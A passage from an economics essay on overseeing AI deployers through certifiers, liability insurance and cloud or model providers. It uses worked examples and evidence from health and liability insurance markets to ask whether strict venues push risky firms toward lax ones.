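A strict venue's approval is a useful signal only if customers can tell strict venues from lax ones and reckless firms cannot easily get the same approval. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that customers may come to see compliance with the AI Act as a sign of quality. But under the Commission's draft of the Act, the makers of most high-risk systems could award themselves the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules, after an internal assessment. A reckless firm could also give itself the mark and use it until an inspector caught the firm.

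### Why a weaker product may need a tougher certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) shows why sellers of weak products can prefer strict certifiers to lenient ones. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades buyers more. A seller therefore wants the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe, and a less attractive product needs a tougher one to persuade them.

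Suppose two firms sell AI agents to businesses. After subtracting the price, one agent is worth $4,000 to a customer and the other $2,000. Each may also cause hidden harm, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. Neither the sellers nor the customers know the amount, but a certifier can discover it. If customers bear all the harm, they expect to lose $5,000 from either agent, so without a certificate they buy neither.

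| | Agent worth $4,000 | Agent worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most harm a certifier can allow and still persuade customers | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Average harm among agents that pass | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of passing | 80% | 40% |

The seller of the less attractive agent needs a certifier twice as strict. It can also make concessions, such as cutting its price. If it cut the price by $1,000, customers would accept a certifier that allowed harm of up to $6,000, and the seller's chance of passing would rise to 60%. In Lerner and Tirole's model, sellers of weaker products choose more credible certifiers and make more concessions.

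"Weaker" here means less attractive to buyers, and the two agents in the example are equally dangerous on average. But a product can also be unattractive because buyers already suspect it is dangerous. A firm whose last agent lost customers' money might need a tougher audit than its rivals to sell the next one. In that case, the strict certifier would attract the deployers customers trust least.

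Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. Bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free patent licences. Friendlier bodies were also more common in mature fields, where the researchers expected technologies to be more attractive. Both patterns fit the theory, although maturity is only a rough guide to how attractive a particular technology is.

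The argument fails when someone other than the buyer bears the harm. Suppose strangers suffer half the harm in the example. Customers then expect to lose only $2,500, so they buy the $4,000 agent without a certificate. They still require one for the $2,000 agent, but accept it from a certifier that allows harm of up to $8,000. If strangers suffer four-fifths of the harm, customers expect to lose $1,000 and buy both agents uncertified, even though each causes more harm on average than it is worth to them. Businesses therefore have much more reason to ask about audits when an agent might pay forged invoices, which hurts them directly, than when it might send misleading messages to strangers.

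Lerner and Tirole's result also depends on how sellers set prices. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models a seller that sets its price after learning whether its product has passed a test. Such a seller chooses either the toughest test available or the softest, because passing the toughest lets it charge much more, while cutting the price reduces the loss from failing the softest. The toughest test is best when buyers start out sceptical and can learn little for themselves, and the softest when they can judge the product well. A new kind of AI agent seems closer to the first case, so its seller might prefer the strictest audit on offer. That preference could reverse as customers gain experience with such agents.

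A seller that starts at a strict certifier may later move to a lenient one. Farhi and colleagues studied sellers who do not know how good their products are and can try a lenient certifier after a strict one refuses them. Suppose a product is worth 10 to its seller if buyers know it is good, 4 if they know it is mediocre, and 7 if they think the two equally likely. A seller that goes straight to a lenient certifier earns 7. A seller that tries the strict certifier first has an even chance of earning 10. If refused, it goes to the lenient one, and the delay reduces the product's value by a tenth.

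If refusals stay secret and buyers don't suspect one, a rejected product still earns 6.3, so trying the strict certifier first is worth 8.15 on average. If refusals are public, a rejected product earns only 3.6 and the average falls to 6.8, so the seller goes straight to the lenient certifier. Secrecy therefore encourages sellers to try the strict certifier, but it also sends rejected products to the lenient one, much as a strict cloud host's test did in the previous section. Buyers may eventually treat a lenient certificate as a sign that the strict certifier rejected the product.

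### When careful firms buy more insurance

Insurance can attract careful customers even if having it doesn't impress anyone else. David de Meza and David Webb analysed this effect, called advantageous selection, in 2001 for a market where people differ in how much they dislike risk.

In 2008 David Cutler, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found signs of this in American data. People who took more risks, for example by smoking or not wearing a seat belt, were less likely to hold life insurance and several other kinds of cover.

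Overconfidence can also keep risky firms out of an insurance pool, as the previous section noted. Suppose 100 AI firms would each pay up to 50% more for cover than the losses they expect, in thousands of dollars:

| | Cautious firms | Overconfident firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 50 | 50 |
| Actual expected loss | 4 | 10 |
| Loss the firm expects | 4 | 2 |
| Most it would pay for cover | 6 | 3 |

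Competition sets the premium at 4. The cautious firms buy, and the overconfident ones think the price is too high.

The result depends on what the overconfident firms believe about their own risk. If they learned their true risk, they would pay up to 15. Insurers that could not tell the firms apart would have to charge 7 to cover everyone, and the cautious firms would refuse. Only the riskier firms would then be insured, and the premium would rise to 10. Learning their true risk would therefore turn advantageous selection into adverse selection, at least until the firms used that knowledge to become safer.

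Trout points out that advantageous selection weakens a standard argument for compulsory insurance. When safe buyers are leaving a pool, a mandate can bring them back and lower the price for everyone. In the example above, the safe buyers are the cautious firms, and they are already insured. A mandate would raise their premium from 4 to 7, while the overconfident firms would pay 7 for cover that costs 10 to provide. Each cautious firm would in effect subsidize an overconfident one by 3 and pay more than it thinks the cover is worth.

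The transfer shrinks if insurers can inspect firms and price them separately. With perfect inspection, cautious firms would still pay 4 but overconfident firms would pay 10, which would give the overconfident firms a reason to take more care. A mandate could also ensure that there is money to compensate victims when an overconfident firm has few assets. Advantageous selection therefore weakens the case for a mandate meant to rescue the insurance pool more than it weakens the case for one meant to protect people the firms might harm.

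Trout says it is unclear whether these patterns apply to firms, since much of the evidence concerns individuals. Surveys of who wants AI cover offer a more direct test. Trout still expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, and favours a narrow mandate requiring a few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Trout prefers this to a broad mandate covering routine losses, because customers and lawsuits already give firms more reason to avoid those.

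### Deployers that do not need to be trusted

Even if most of these arguments are right, tighter oversight could still push the riskiest deployers toward lax venues. Access to the European market matters to a company that sells openly to Europeans and has assets that regulators can take in fines. A strict audit helps a firm that must persuade a bank or a hospital to buy from it. A fraudster who uses an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts doesn't need a certificate or outside investors, and would gain little from liability insurance. An honest but reckless firm may not need a good reputation either, if its product is cheap and its mistakes mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

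Strict venues could therefore keep nearly all their business and lose much of the risk. Suppose a strict venue tightens its terms and 5 of its 100 deployers, who account for half of all expected harm, move to a lax venue. The strict venue has kept 95% of its customers and may reasonably call its policy a commercial success, but the lax venue has a concentration ratio of 10 (50% of the expected harm divided by 5% of the deployers).

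## The case that the riskiest deployers were never under oversight

On the third view, the most dangerous deployers, such as fraudsters, already operate beyond the reach of insurers, regulators, cloud hosts and model providers. So when one of these tightens its terms, the deployers that move elsewhere are mostly those of moderate risk.

Suppose 100 deployers have these expected harms:

| Deployers | Number | Expected harm each, per year | Total |
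|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, under oversight | 80 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Middling, under oversight | 15 | $8,000 | $120,000 |
| Dangerous, under no oversight | 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 |

The strict venues tighten their terms, and ten deployers of middling risk leave to operate without oversight. The share of expected harm outside oversight rises from 80% to 88%, but the concentration ratio there falls from 16 to just under 6 because the ten are much less dangerous than the five who were already there. Even if all ten become twice as harmful after leaving, total harm rises by only 8%. The ten were among the strict venues' riskiest customers, as the first view predicts, but all of those venues' customers together accounted for only 20% of expected harm before the ten left.

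### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

Liability law gives a firm a reason to be careful only if the firm has something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make them liable for $30,000.

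A hypothetical AI firm has $2 million in assets and a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. A safeguard costing $100,000 a year would halve that chance.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| The firm's own expected loss | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The safeguard prevents $250,000 of expected harm but saves the firm only $10,000, so the firm does without it. The firm would also keep running a product that earned it $50,000 a year, even though the product's expected harm is ten times that.

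Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. If courts treat the safeguard as sufficient care, installing it removes the firm's whole expected loss instead of half. A firm that cares only about its average outcome would then install the safeguard if it had more than $10 million in assets, rather than the $20 million needed under strict liability. A firm with $2 million wouldn't install it under either rule.

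Trout describes a complication raised by the economist Randolph Beard. Part of a firm's safety spending costs it nothing, because victims might otherwise have taken that money. In this example the effect is worth only $500 a year, because even with the safeguard the firm has a 1-in-200 chance of losing everything. Trout also reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem.

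### Why the firm refuses insurance

Full cover priced at exactly the firm's expected claims would cost $500,000 a year. The firm would be paying that to avoid an expected loss of $20,000, and the other 96% of the premium would cover harm it could never have paid for. Shavell proves that if a firm in this position cares only about its average outcome, it will buy no cover, even at a fair price.

A firm that dislikes risk will buy full cover if it has enough to protect. Suppose it values money by its square root, like the firms in the Rothschild–Stiglitz example. If its assets are *y* million dollars, full cover is worth √(*y* − 0.5) and going without is worth 0.99√*y*. Full cover becomes the better choice once the firm's assets exceed about $25 million, half the harm it might cause.

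A firm may refuse insurance even when the insurer knows its risk precisely and offers the right price, so an insurance pool can be stable and profitable while some of the most dangerous firms stay outside it. This differs from unravelling, in which insurers lose safe customers because they cannot identify them.

### Short-lived firms and people who ignore the law

Many AI start-ups have few assets, and limited liability usually protects their founders' own money. Shavell noted that American states typically let people set up a company with no minimum capital. A firm that expects to close within a year can also ignore harm that would appear later. Larger companies can similarly limit what they stand to lose by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court makes the parent company pay.

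However, having few assets protects a firm only against losses larger than those assets. A $60,000 fine would still hurt the firm in the example, as would losing access to a model its product depends on. Insurers and the threat of large lawsuits may therefore do little to restrain small firms, but a cloud host or model provider could still restrain them by cutting off access.

People who intend harm are harder to regulate. Nobody can buy liability insurance for a deliberate attack, so Trout limits the case for insurers as regulators to accidents and concedes that "insurers will never replace the police." A licence requirement also does little to stop someone who never applies for one. Shavell suggested that the threat of prison can deter people who have no assets to lose, although criminal punishment is costly for society and the authorities must first find the offender.

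It is hard to tell how much AI-related harm such people cause. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. The third view depends heavily on the 80% figure in the opening example, which could be far too high or too low.

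### Companies that insure themselves

Some very large companies do without outside insurers because they can pay for losses themselves. They may set money aside or create a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects insurers to exclude catastrophic AI risks and the major AI companies to respond by using captives, as Google and Microsoft already do.

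Leading AI companies have already had trouble buying enough cover. According to a Financial Times story that Reuters reported but could not verify, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower (Dey, 2025). OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive insurer. Anthropic's copyright settlement with a group of authors cost $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported maximum. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, and that the company warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

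A captive insurer is a weak overseer because its parent company controls it. An independent insurer can threaten to cancel a policy unless a company fixes a problem, but a captive's managers answer to the company they would be threatening. The premiums also stay within the group if the parent makes no claims.

A company with a captive insurer still has more reason to be careful than a judgment-proof one. If it has enough assets to pay for an accident, it bears the whole loss. It may even take more care than a company whose outside insurer cannot see what it is doing. Its incentive weakens only for disasters larger than its assets.

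### Could AI developers pay?

Trout tested whether leading AI developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion, roughly the most cover that a single company can buy from commercial insurers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but many start-ups plausibly could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because investors might have responded to a disaster by giving them more money or by trying to pull out.

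Those figures date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May 2026 and that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A $20 billion liability would equal about five months of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate.

Trout had earlier treated the judgment-proof problem as the main distortion in the industry, but concluded from this exercise that other distortions, including the race for market share, matter at least as much. Trout suspects that requiring OpenAI or xAI to hold $20 billion in cash would hardly change how their chief executives behave. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but this conclusion runs against its commercial interest because it weakens a standard argument for compulsory insurance.

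Weil (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* by considering much larger disasters. He argues that the largest harms AI might cause far exceed any AI company's liquidation value, and that court judgments above that value "deter nothing." He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Even if OpenAI could turn its entire $852 billion valuation into cash, it could pay only about 5% of that amount, close to the 4% of a $50 million harm that the $2 million firm could pay.

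The disagreement therefore depends on which disasters account for most of the risk. Suppose a company has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $20 billion of harm and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $16 trillion. The expected harm is $200 million from the smaller disaster and $1.6 billion from the larger one, so a company that could pay for the smaller one in full would still ignore most of its expected harm. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. But both probabilities in the example are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

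Outside insurance may do little even for companies that buy it. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to follow cyber insurers. Most cyber insurers base premiums on a client's revenue and industry because the client's security is hard to assess. If the $2 million firm bought cover on those terms, the $100,000 safeguard would not lower its premium. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to exclude or cap some large AI risks, and think the shortage of large policies may lead some companies to ignore catastrophic risks entirely.

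Trout is more optimistic, partly because some cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise as a company does more business, which discourages excessive activity, though not carelessness.

All this concerns only insurance and liability. Governments can find and inspect leading AI developers more easily than any other deployers, so these developers only partly fit the third view.

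### Open-weight models

Open-weight models also put deployers beyond the model provider's oversight. As the first section noted, no provider can cut off a firm that runs such a model on its own machines. The developer can attach conditions to the licence, but it cannot see what the firm does with the model, so it will rarely know if someone breaks them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

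How much this weakens strict providers depends on how good the alternatives are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are still some months behind. A deployer that leaves a strict provider for an open-weight model therefore gives up only months of progress.

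Customers will accept a provider's terms only if the terms cost them less than that advantage is worth. In the earlier example of compulsory reviews after serious errors, the careful firm paid $4,000 a year to keep a model worth $10,000 more to it than the best alternative. If a new open-weight model reduced that advantage to $3,000, the rule that had driven out only the reckless firm would drive out the careful one too, and the provider would oversee neither.

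Even a short delay in getting the newest model can matter for some kinds of harm. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software might need that model, and a few months could give the software's owners time to find and fix those flaws first. A fraudster who wants convincing fake invoices probably doesn't need it.

An insurer could still influence a developer before it releases a model. Under Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance, if a developer decided to publish a model's parameters, its insurer would reassess the risk and the premium. But this would affect only developers required to carry insurance, and models already in circulation would remain available.

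### What can still reach them

Few deployers are beyond the reach of every organisation they deal with. A start-up with no assets may still rent computers and pay for a model. A company with its own captive insurer still has regulators. A business that runs an open-weight model in its own office needs customers and a way to take their money, and a fraudster needs somewhere to receive stolen funds. Websites that generate abusive sexual images need someone to host them. Some offenders also start under oversight, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported closing accounts that criminals were using.

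Business customers that require proof of insurance can also make a firm buy cover it would otherwise refuse, but they may not require enough to change its behaviour much. If a client required $5 million of cover from the firm in the example, a fair premium would be $50,000 a year, and the policy would pay for a tenth of the $50 million harm.

Governments can require deployers to have assets or insurance before they operate, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may also keep out firms that have few assets but do worthwhile work. A bank or an app store could check for proof of insurance before dealing with a firm, but someone running an open-weight model at home to deceive strangers would never have to show it.

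## Do insurance pools unravel? Evidence from health and liability cover

Theory shows how an insurance pool can unravel, but not how often real ones do. Economists have studied this mostly in health, life and car insurance, where they have good records on individual buyers. There is less evidence on corporate liability insurance, which is the closest precedent for insuring AI deployers.

### Harvard's generous health plan

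Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, followed one pool from stability to collapse. Harvard University offered its staff a generous health plan with a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper plans from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which restrict that choice. Harvard paid most of the extra cost of the generous plan, and about 20% of staff chose it. In 1995, with its benefits budget in deficit, Harvard began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee picked. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time staff, did not accept the change until 1996, which gave Cutler and Reber a comparison group. For family cover, the figures were:

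| Year | Extra cost of generous plan, new rule from 1995 | Share choosing it | Extra cost of generous plan, new rule from 1996 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $519 | 25% | $519 | 11% |
| 1995 | $1,017 | 21% | $522 | 11% |
| 1996 | $2,167 | 14% | $2,167 | 4% |

Each group began to leave only when its own price rose, and the healthier members left first. Those who quit at the end of 1995 had cost the plan 20% less than its average member that year, while those who stayed had cost 11% more. The plan lost money in 1995, so its insurer raised the premium by about 16% after inflation. It lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it.

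Hardly anyone went without insurance as a result, because staff moved to the cheaper plans. Cutler and Reber estimate that employees who would have preferred the generous plan lost the equivalent of 2–4% of Harvard's earlier spending on health insurance. Harvard saved 5–8%, mainly because insurers accepted lower profits to win its business.

Harvard could see much of the risk, because older staff cost more and it knew everyone's age, but it did not vary its contribution by age. A pool can therefore unravel even when information about risk is available, if nobody acts on it. An insurer that set AI firms' premiums by turnover alone would face the same danger, even if it had a safety audit of each firm.

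### States that banned risk-based prices

In the early 1990s several American states barred health insurers from using what they knew about applicants to set prices or refuse cover. Community rating requires an insurer to charge everyone the same price for a given plan, and guaranteed issue requires it to accept everyone who applies. New York imposed both rules in April 1993 on insurance for individuals and small firms, and one insurer, Mutual of Omaha, raised its price for single men under 30 by 170%. The New York Health Foundation (2011) published estimates that the state's individual market shrank from 750,000 people in 1993 to fewer than 100,000 in 2008.

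New Jersey adopted similar rules for individual insurance in the same year. *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey* (Monheit, Cantor and colleagues, 2004) reports that membership fell from 186,130 at the end of 1995 to 84,968 at the end of 2001, while premiums doubled or tripled. The average age of new adult members rose from 42 in 1996 to 48 in 2002.

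These figures look like a "death spiral", the insurance industry's term for a pool's collapse, but other changes happened at the same time. In New Jersey, a rule for sharing losses had encouraged small insurers to underprice their plans, and one of them later raised the price of a plan by 415% in two years. The state also closed a subsidy scheme that had helped up to 20,000 people, and a growing economy gave more residents insurance through work. In New York, amendments in 1996 restricted the individual market to standard HMO plans and a variant that covers some outside doctors, according to Hall's study of the reform.

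New Jersey's programme lost 41% of its members between 1996 and 2000, while individual coverage nationally fell by only 4%. Monheit and colleagues did not conclude that community rating caused the decline, but they found that membership kept falling by about 3% a quarter after 1998, when most of the other causes had weakened.

Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, estimated the effect of New York's community rating rules by comparing the state with Pennsylvania, which had no such rules, and Connecticut, which had milder ones. After 1993 the share of New York's small-firm workers with private insurance fell, and the insured became older. But much the same happened in the other two states, and at large firms, which the rules did not cover. Buchmueller and DiNardo's preferred estimate of the effect on coverage was zero, with a margin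 of error of just under 3 percentage points.

The type of insurance did change. The share of New York's small firms offering an HMO more than doubled, rising about 23 percentage points relative to the other two states. This fits Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, in which low-risk customers buy less cover rather than none. New Jersey later saw a similar split. Cantor, Koller and colleagues (2020) report that a limited plan introduced in 2003 was very popular, while comprehensive plans kept losing members.

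The number of people insured can also stay stable while the mix of buyers changes. Lo Sasso (2011) describes research with Ithai Lurie on the states that adopted both rules. People in excellent health became 22% less likely to hold individual insurance, and young single men in excellent health became 54–59% less likely. People in poor health became 34–49% more likely to hold it. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the pool grew sicker without shrinking much.

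Clemens (2014), in *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, found a larger drop in coverage. Within three years, coverage in the markets subject to the rules had fallen by about 8 percentage points compared with markets elsewhere. Clemens argues that earlier studies missed this because they averaged over a period when coverage was still falling. That probably explains only part of the difference, because a steady fall from zero to 8 points would average about 4, which is still outside Buchmueller and DiNardo's margin of error. Clemens also studied several reforming states, while Buchmueller and DiNardo studied one.

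Clemens also has evidence that costly members caused the decline. When states extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults in poor health, private coverage recovered in community-rated markets but not in others. In an invented example in the paper, 20 of 300 people have expected health costs of $10,000 and the rest have expected costs of $3,000 or $5,000. If insurers can charge by risk, 67% buy insurance, but if insurers must charge everyone the same, only 3% do. Moving the 20 costliest people to a public programme raises private coverage to 52%. A pool of AI firms might be just as sensitive to a handful of very dangerous members.

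More recently, Curto (2022) studied the policies that older Americans buy to supplement Medicare, their public health insurance. Curto compared otherwise similar people living within 25 miles of a boundary between different pricing rules, and also found that community rating combined with guaranteed issue led to substantial adverse selection.

Insurers sometimes leave before their customers do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A cautionary tale in healthcare reform*, the three largest insurers in Washington state stopped selling to individuals after it adopted such rules. Washington and Kentucky then rolled back their rules.

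### Why insurers reject people they could charge more

Insurers that are free to charge by risk still turn some applicants away. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, notes that the four largest American health insurers rejected one in seven applications for individual cover between 2007 and 2009. It is not obvious why they didn't quote a higher price instead, since few rejected applicants are certain to claim. Among older people whom insurers would refuse long-term care cover, fewer than one in four entered a nursing home within five years.

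Hendren's explanation is that people with a visible health problem often know more than insurers about how it will turn out. An insurer can see that an applicant has had a stroke, but she also knows whether her children would look after her and whether she is willing to do physiotherapy. Any policy that attracts her will also attract everyone whose prospects are worse, so she can buy insurance only if she will pay enough to cover the average risk of everyone at least as likely to claim as she is. If no applicant will pay that much, insurers cannot sell to the group at any price.

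The model compares two prices. Someone with probability *p* of a loss gives up money if the loss doesn't happen in order to receive an extra dollar if it does. The fair price of that dollar is *p*/(1 − *p*). The insurer has to charge the same formula with *p* replaced by the average probability among everyone at or above *p*. Suppose the insurer knows only that a group's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%:

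| Applicant's own probability of loss | Average among those at least as risky | Fair price of a dollar | Price the insurer needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | $0.25 | $1.50 | 6 |
| 50% | 75% | $1.00 | $3.00 | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | $4.00 | $9.00 | 2.25 |

Nobody in this group could buy insurance for less than twice its fair price. If the probabilities ranged only from 4% to 6%, even the safest person could buy it for 26% more than the fair price.

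To measure the gap in real markets, Hendren used a long-running survey that asked older Americans to estimate their own chances of, for example, entering a nursing home within five years, and later recorded whether they had. Hendren used insurers' internal guidelines to identify respondents they would reject. This group's answers helped predict what happened to them, even after Hendren allowed for the information insurers use to set prices. For a market to exist, people in the group would have had to pay at least 82% above the fair price for long-term care insurance, 66% for disability insurance and 42% for life insurance. Among people whom insurers would accept, the estimated markups were lower and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

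The long-term care result is the most convincing. Earlier research suggests that most 65-year-olds would not pay more than 60% above the fair price for that cover. For disability insurance, estimates of what people would pay range from 46% to 109% above the fair price, so some of those rejected might have bought cover at 66% above it. In life insurance, the difference between the rejected and accepted groups could be due to chance. Hendren also lacked results from the blood and urine tests that some insurers use, so those insurers may have had some of what looked like private knowledge.

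Hendren concludes that there is "one way to be healthy" but many hidden ways to be sick. Something similar may be true of AI firms. An insurer might learn that a firm's agent has caused a serious loss, while only the firm's engineers know whether they fixed the cause. If the insurer refused every firm with such a record, its remaining customers could look stable and profitable, and the effect of hidden information would show up only among the firms it had turned away.

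### Car insurance and the correlation test

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, looked for hidden information among people insurers do accept. French drivers must insure against harm to others but can choose whether to also buy comprehensive cover for their own cars. If drivers know something about their own risk that the insurer doesn't, those who choose more cover should have more accidents.

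People with new cars may buy more cover and also drive differently, so the test compares drivers who look the same to the insurer. Suppose 1,000 drivers share the same age, type of car and region, and 400 of them buy comprehensive cover. If 32 of those 400 and 48 of the other 600 have an accident, the rate is 8% in both groups and the test finds no link between cover and accidents. If the accident counts are instead 44 and 36, the rates are 11% and 6%. That gap could come from adverse selection or from moral hazard.

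Drivers differ in many ways, so Chiappori and Salanié used two equations to predict who would buy more cover and who would have an accident, based on everything the insurer knows. They then checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted. Among young French drivers, they found no such link.

This result could mean that young drivers know no more about their risk than their insurers do, in which case hidden information poses no threat to the pool. It could also mean that adverse selection among some drivers cancels out advantageous selection among others, in which case the pool depends on a balance that a change in prices could upset. Hendren also points out that the test covers only people who hold insurance, so it cannot detect private knowledge among those whom insurers reject.

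Other studies of car insurance reached different conclusions. *Asymmetric information in insurance*, by Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, extended the test to a wider range of markets and found a positive correlation in French data. Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow reported evidence of hidden information in 1994, but Georges Dionne and two colleagues later concluded that it probably came from an incomplete statistical model.

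### The liability insurance crisis of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s many American businesses, towns and professionals suddenly found liability insurance expensive or impossible to buy. Premiums for general liability cover roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986. Insurers also sold less cover for the money. They cut Hartford, Connecticut's limit from $31 million to $4 million, according to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, an article by the Yale law professor George Priest. Mississauga, in Canada, paid twice as much for $7 million of cover as it had paid for $15 million.

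Priest blamed the courts in his main article on the crisis, *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). Since the 1960s they had made companies liable for more kinds of injury, partly to make sure victims received compensation. He argued that this raised the average risk and also widened the differences in risk among companies in the same pool.

Suppose five manufacturers have expected losses between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and each would pay 20% more than its own expected loss. The safest would pay up to 10.8, so all five stay. If wider liability then spreads their expected losses evenly from 10 to 50, as with the five deployers in the earlier example, only the two riskiest remain. Priest argued that safer companies were leaving in this way to insure themselves. Insurers then had to raise premiums, cut limits and withdraw some kinds of cover.

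Companies can leave a pool more easily than people can. Few families could pay for a long hospital stay, but a large company can meet many claims out of its income, and its shareholders can spread their risk by owning other shares. A large company will therefore pay less for insurance, relative to its expected losses, than a family would. If Priest was right, pools of companies are more fragile than the health plans at Harvard or in New Jersey.

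Other economists and lawyers gave explanations for the crisis other than unravelling. Some pointed to falling interest rates, because insurers invest premiums until they pay claims. In 1981, when five-year US government bonds paid about 14%, an insurer needed $52,000 to cover a $100,000 claim due in five years. In 1986, at about 7%, it needed $71,000. That would justify a 37% increase in premiums, or 88% if the claim was due in ten years. Falling interest rates could explain part of the increase, but not a tripling of premiums unless insurers had also been charging too little beforehand.

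Ralph Winter and Anne Gron emphasised insurers' capital, the money that backs their promises to pay. Heavy losses reduce it, and raising more from investors is slow and expensive. Until insurers rebuild their capital, they sell less cover at higher prices to safe and risky customers alike.

Uncertainty about future law could have the same effect. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, expects 10 claims and would see more than 20 only about once in 600 years. If a court ruling doubles the chance of a claim on every policy, the average rises to 20. Selling more policies does not dilute this risk, because the ruling affects all of them at once.

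The timing of the crisis counts against Priest's explanation. Courts had been widening liability for two decades, yet the crisis developed within a couple of years and had eased by the end of the 1980s. That pattern fits a shortage of capital, which ends as insurers earn it back, better than an unravelling pool, which has no obvious way to win back the safest members it has lost. However, the recovery may also be partly due to the laws limiting liability that many states passed in 1986 and 1987.

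Insurers' margins also help to separate the explanations. If premiums rose only because the remaining customers were riskier, claims should have risen in step and margins should have stayed about the same, whereas a shortage of capital should have widened them. Gron found that in several types of property and liability insurance, margins tended to widen after capital fell.

Changes to the policies suggest that insurers were worried about the law. In 1986 the industry introduced a standard liability policy that covered only claims made while the policy was in force. Earlier policies had usually covered any injury that happened during the policy period, even if the victim sued years later. The new form protected insurers from later court rulings but did little to separate safe customers from risky ones.

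Priest's account fits the growth of self-insurance, but so do the other explanations, since companies also insure themselves when a shortage of capital makes cover expensive. For the pool to have unravelled, the companies that left must have been safer than those that stayed. Medical spending records at Harvard showed such a difference directly, whereas Priest's evidence about companies was much less direct.

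In *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*, Kenneth Abraham concluded that no single explanation was enough, but that the main long-term cause was a legal climate that made it risky to insure businesses and professionals. This supports Priest's view that the law was responsible, but it doesn't show that pools unravelled. Courts have decided few cases about who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake, and insurers could withdraw from AI cover for that reason alone, even if their customers know no more about the risks than they do. Careful and reckless firms would then lose cover together, rather than the careful leaving the pool and the reckless staying in it.

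### What the insurer cannot learn

A pool need not unravel, even with a very wide range of risk, if the insurer can see the differences and charge for them. Suppose the insurer of the five deployers, whose expected losses range from 10 to 50, had a questionnaire that showed only which deployers had expected losses below 30. It could price the two groups separately, and three deployers would buy cover instead of two. If a better test revealed each deployer's expected loss, all five would buy.

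Buyers may also know less about their own risk than the theory assumes. Siegelman (2004) argued that scholars had exaggerated the threat of adverse selection, partly because an insurer with records of thousands of customers may judge a customer's risk better than the customer can. Alma Cohen's 2005 study of car insurance in Israel found that customers who bought more cover had more accidents if they were experienced drivers, but not if they were new ones. People apparently learned about their own risk by driving, which may be why Chiappori and Salanié found no such link among young drivers in France.

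AI deployers could follow a similar path. A firm launching its first agent has little idea how often it will fail, so the firm knows little more than its insurer. A year later the firm has records of errors, complaints and near misses. If the insurer can inspect those records and trust that they are complete, it can learn as the firm does. If it relies on a yearly questionnaire, the firm's advantage will grow. Some knowledge would stay private even if the insurer could see all the records. A firm's managers may know that they plan to drop a safety check next quarter, just as a stroke patient may know that she won't do her physiotherapy.

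## What the AI insurance market shows so far

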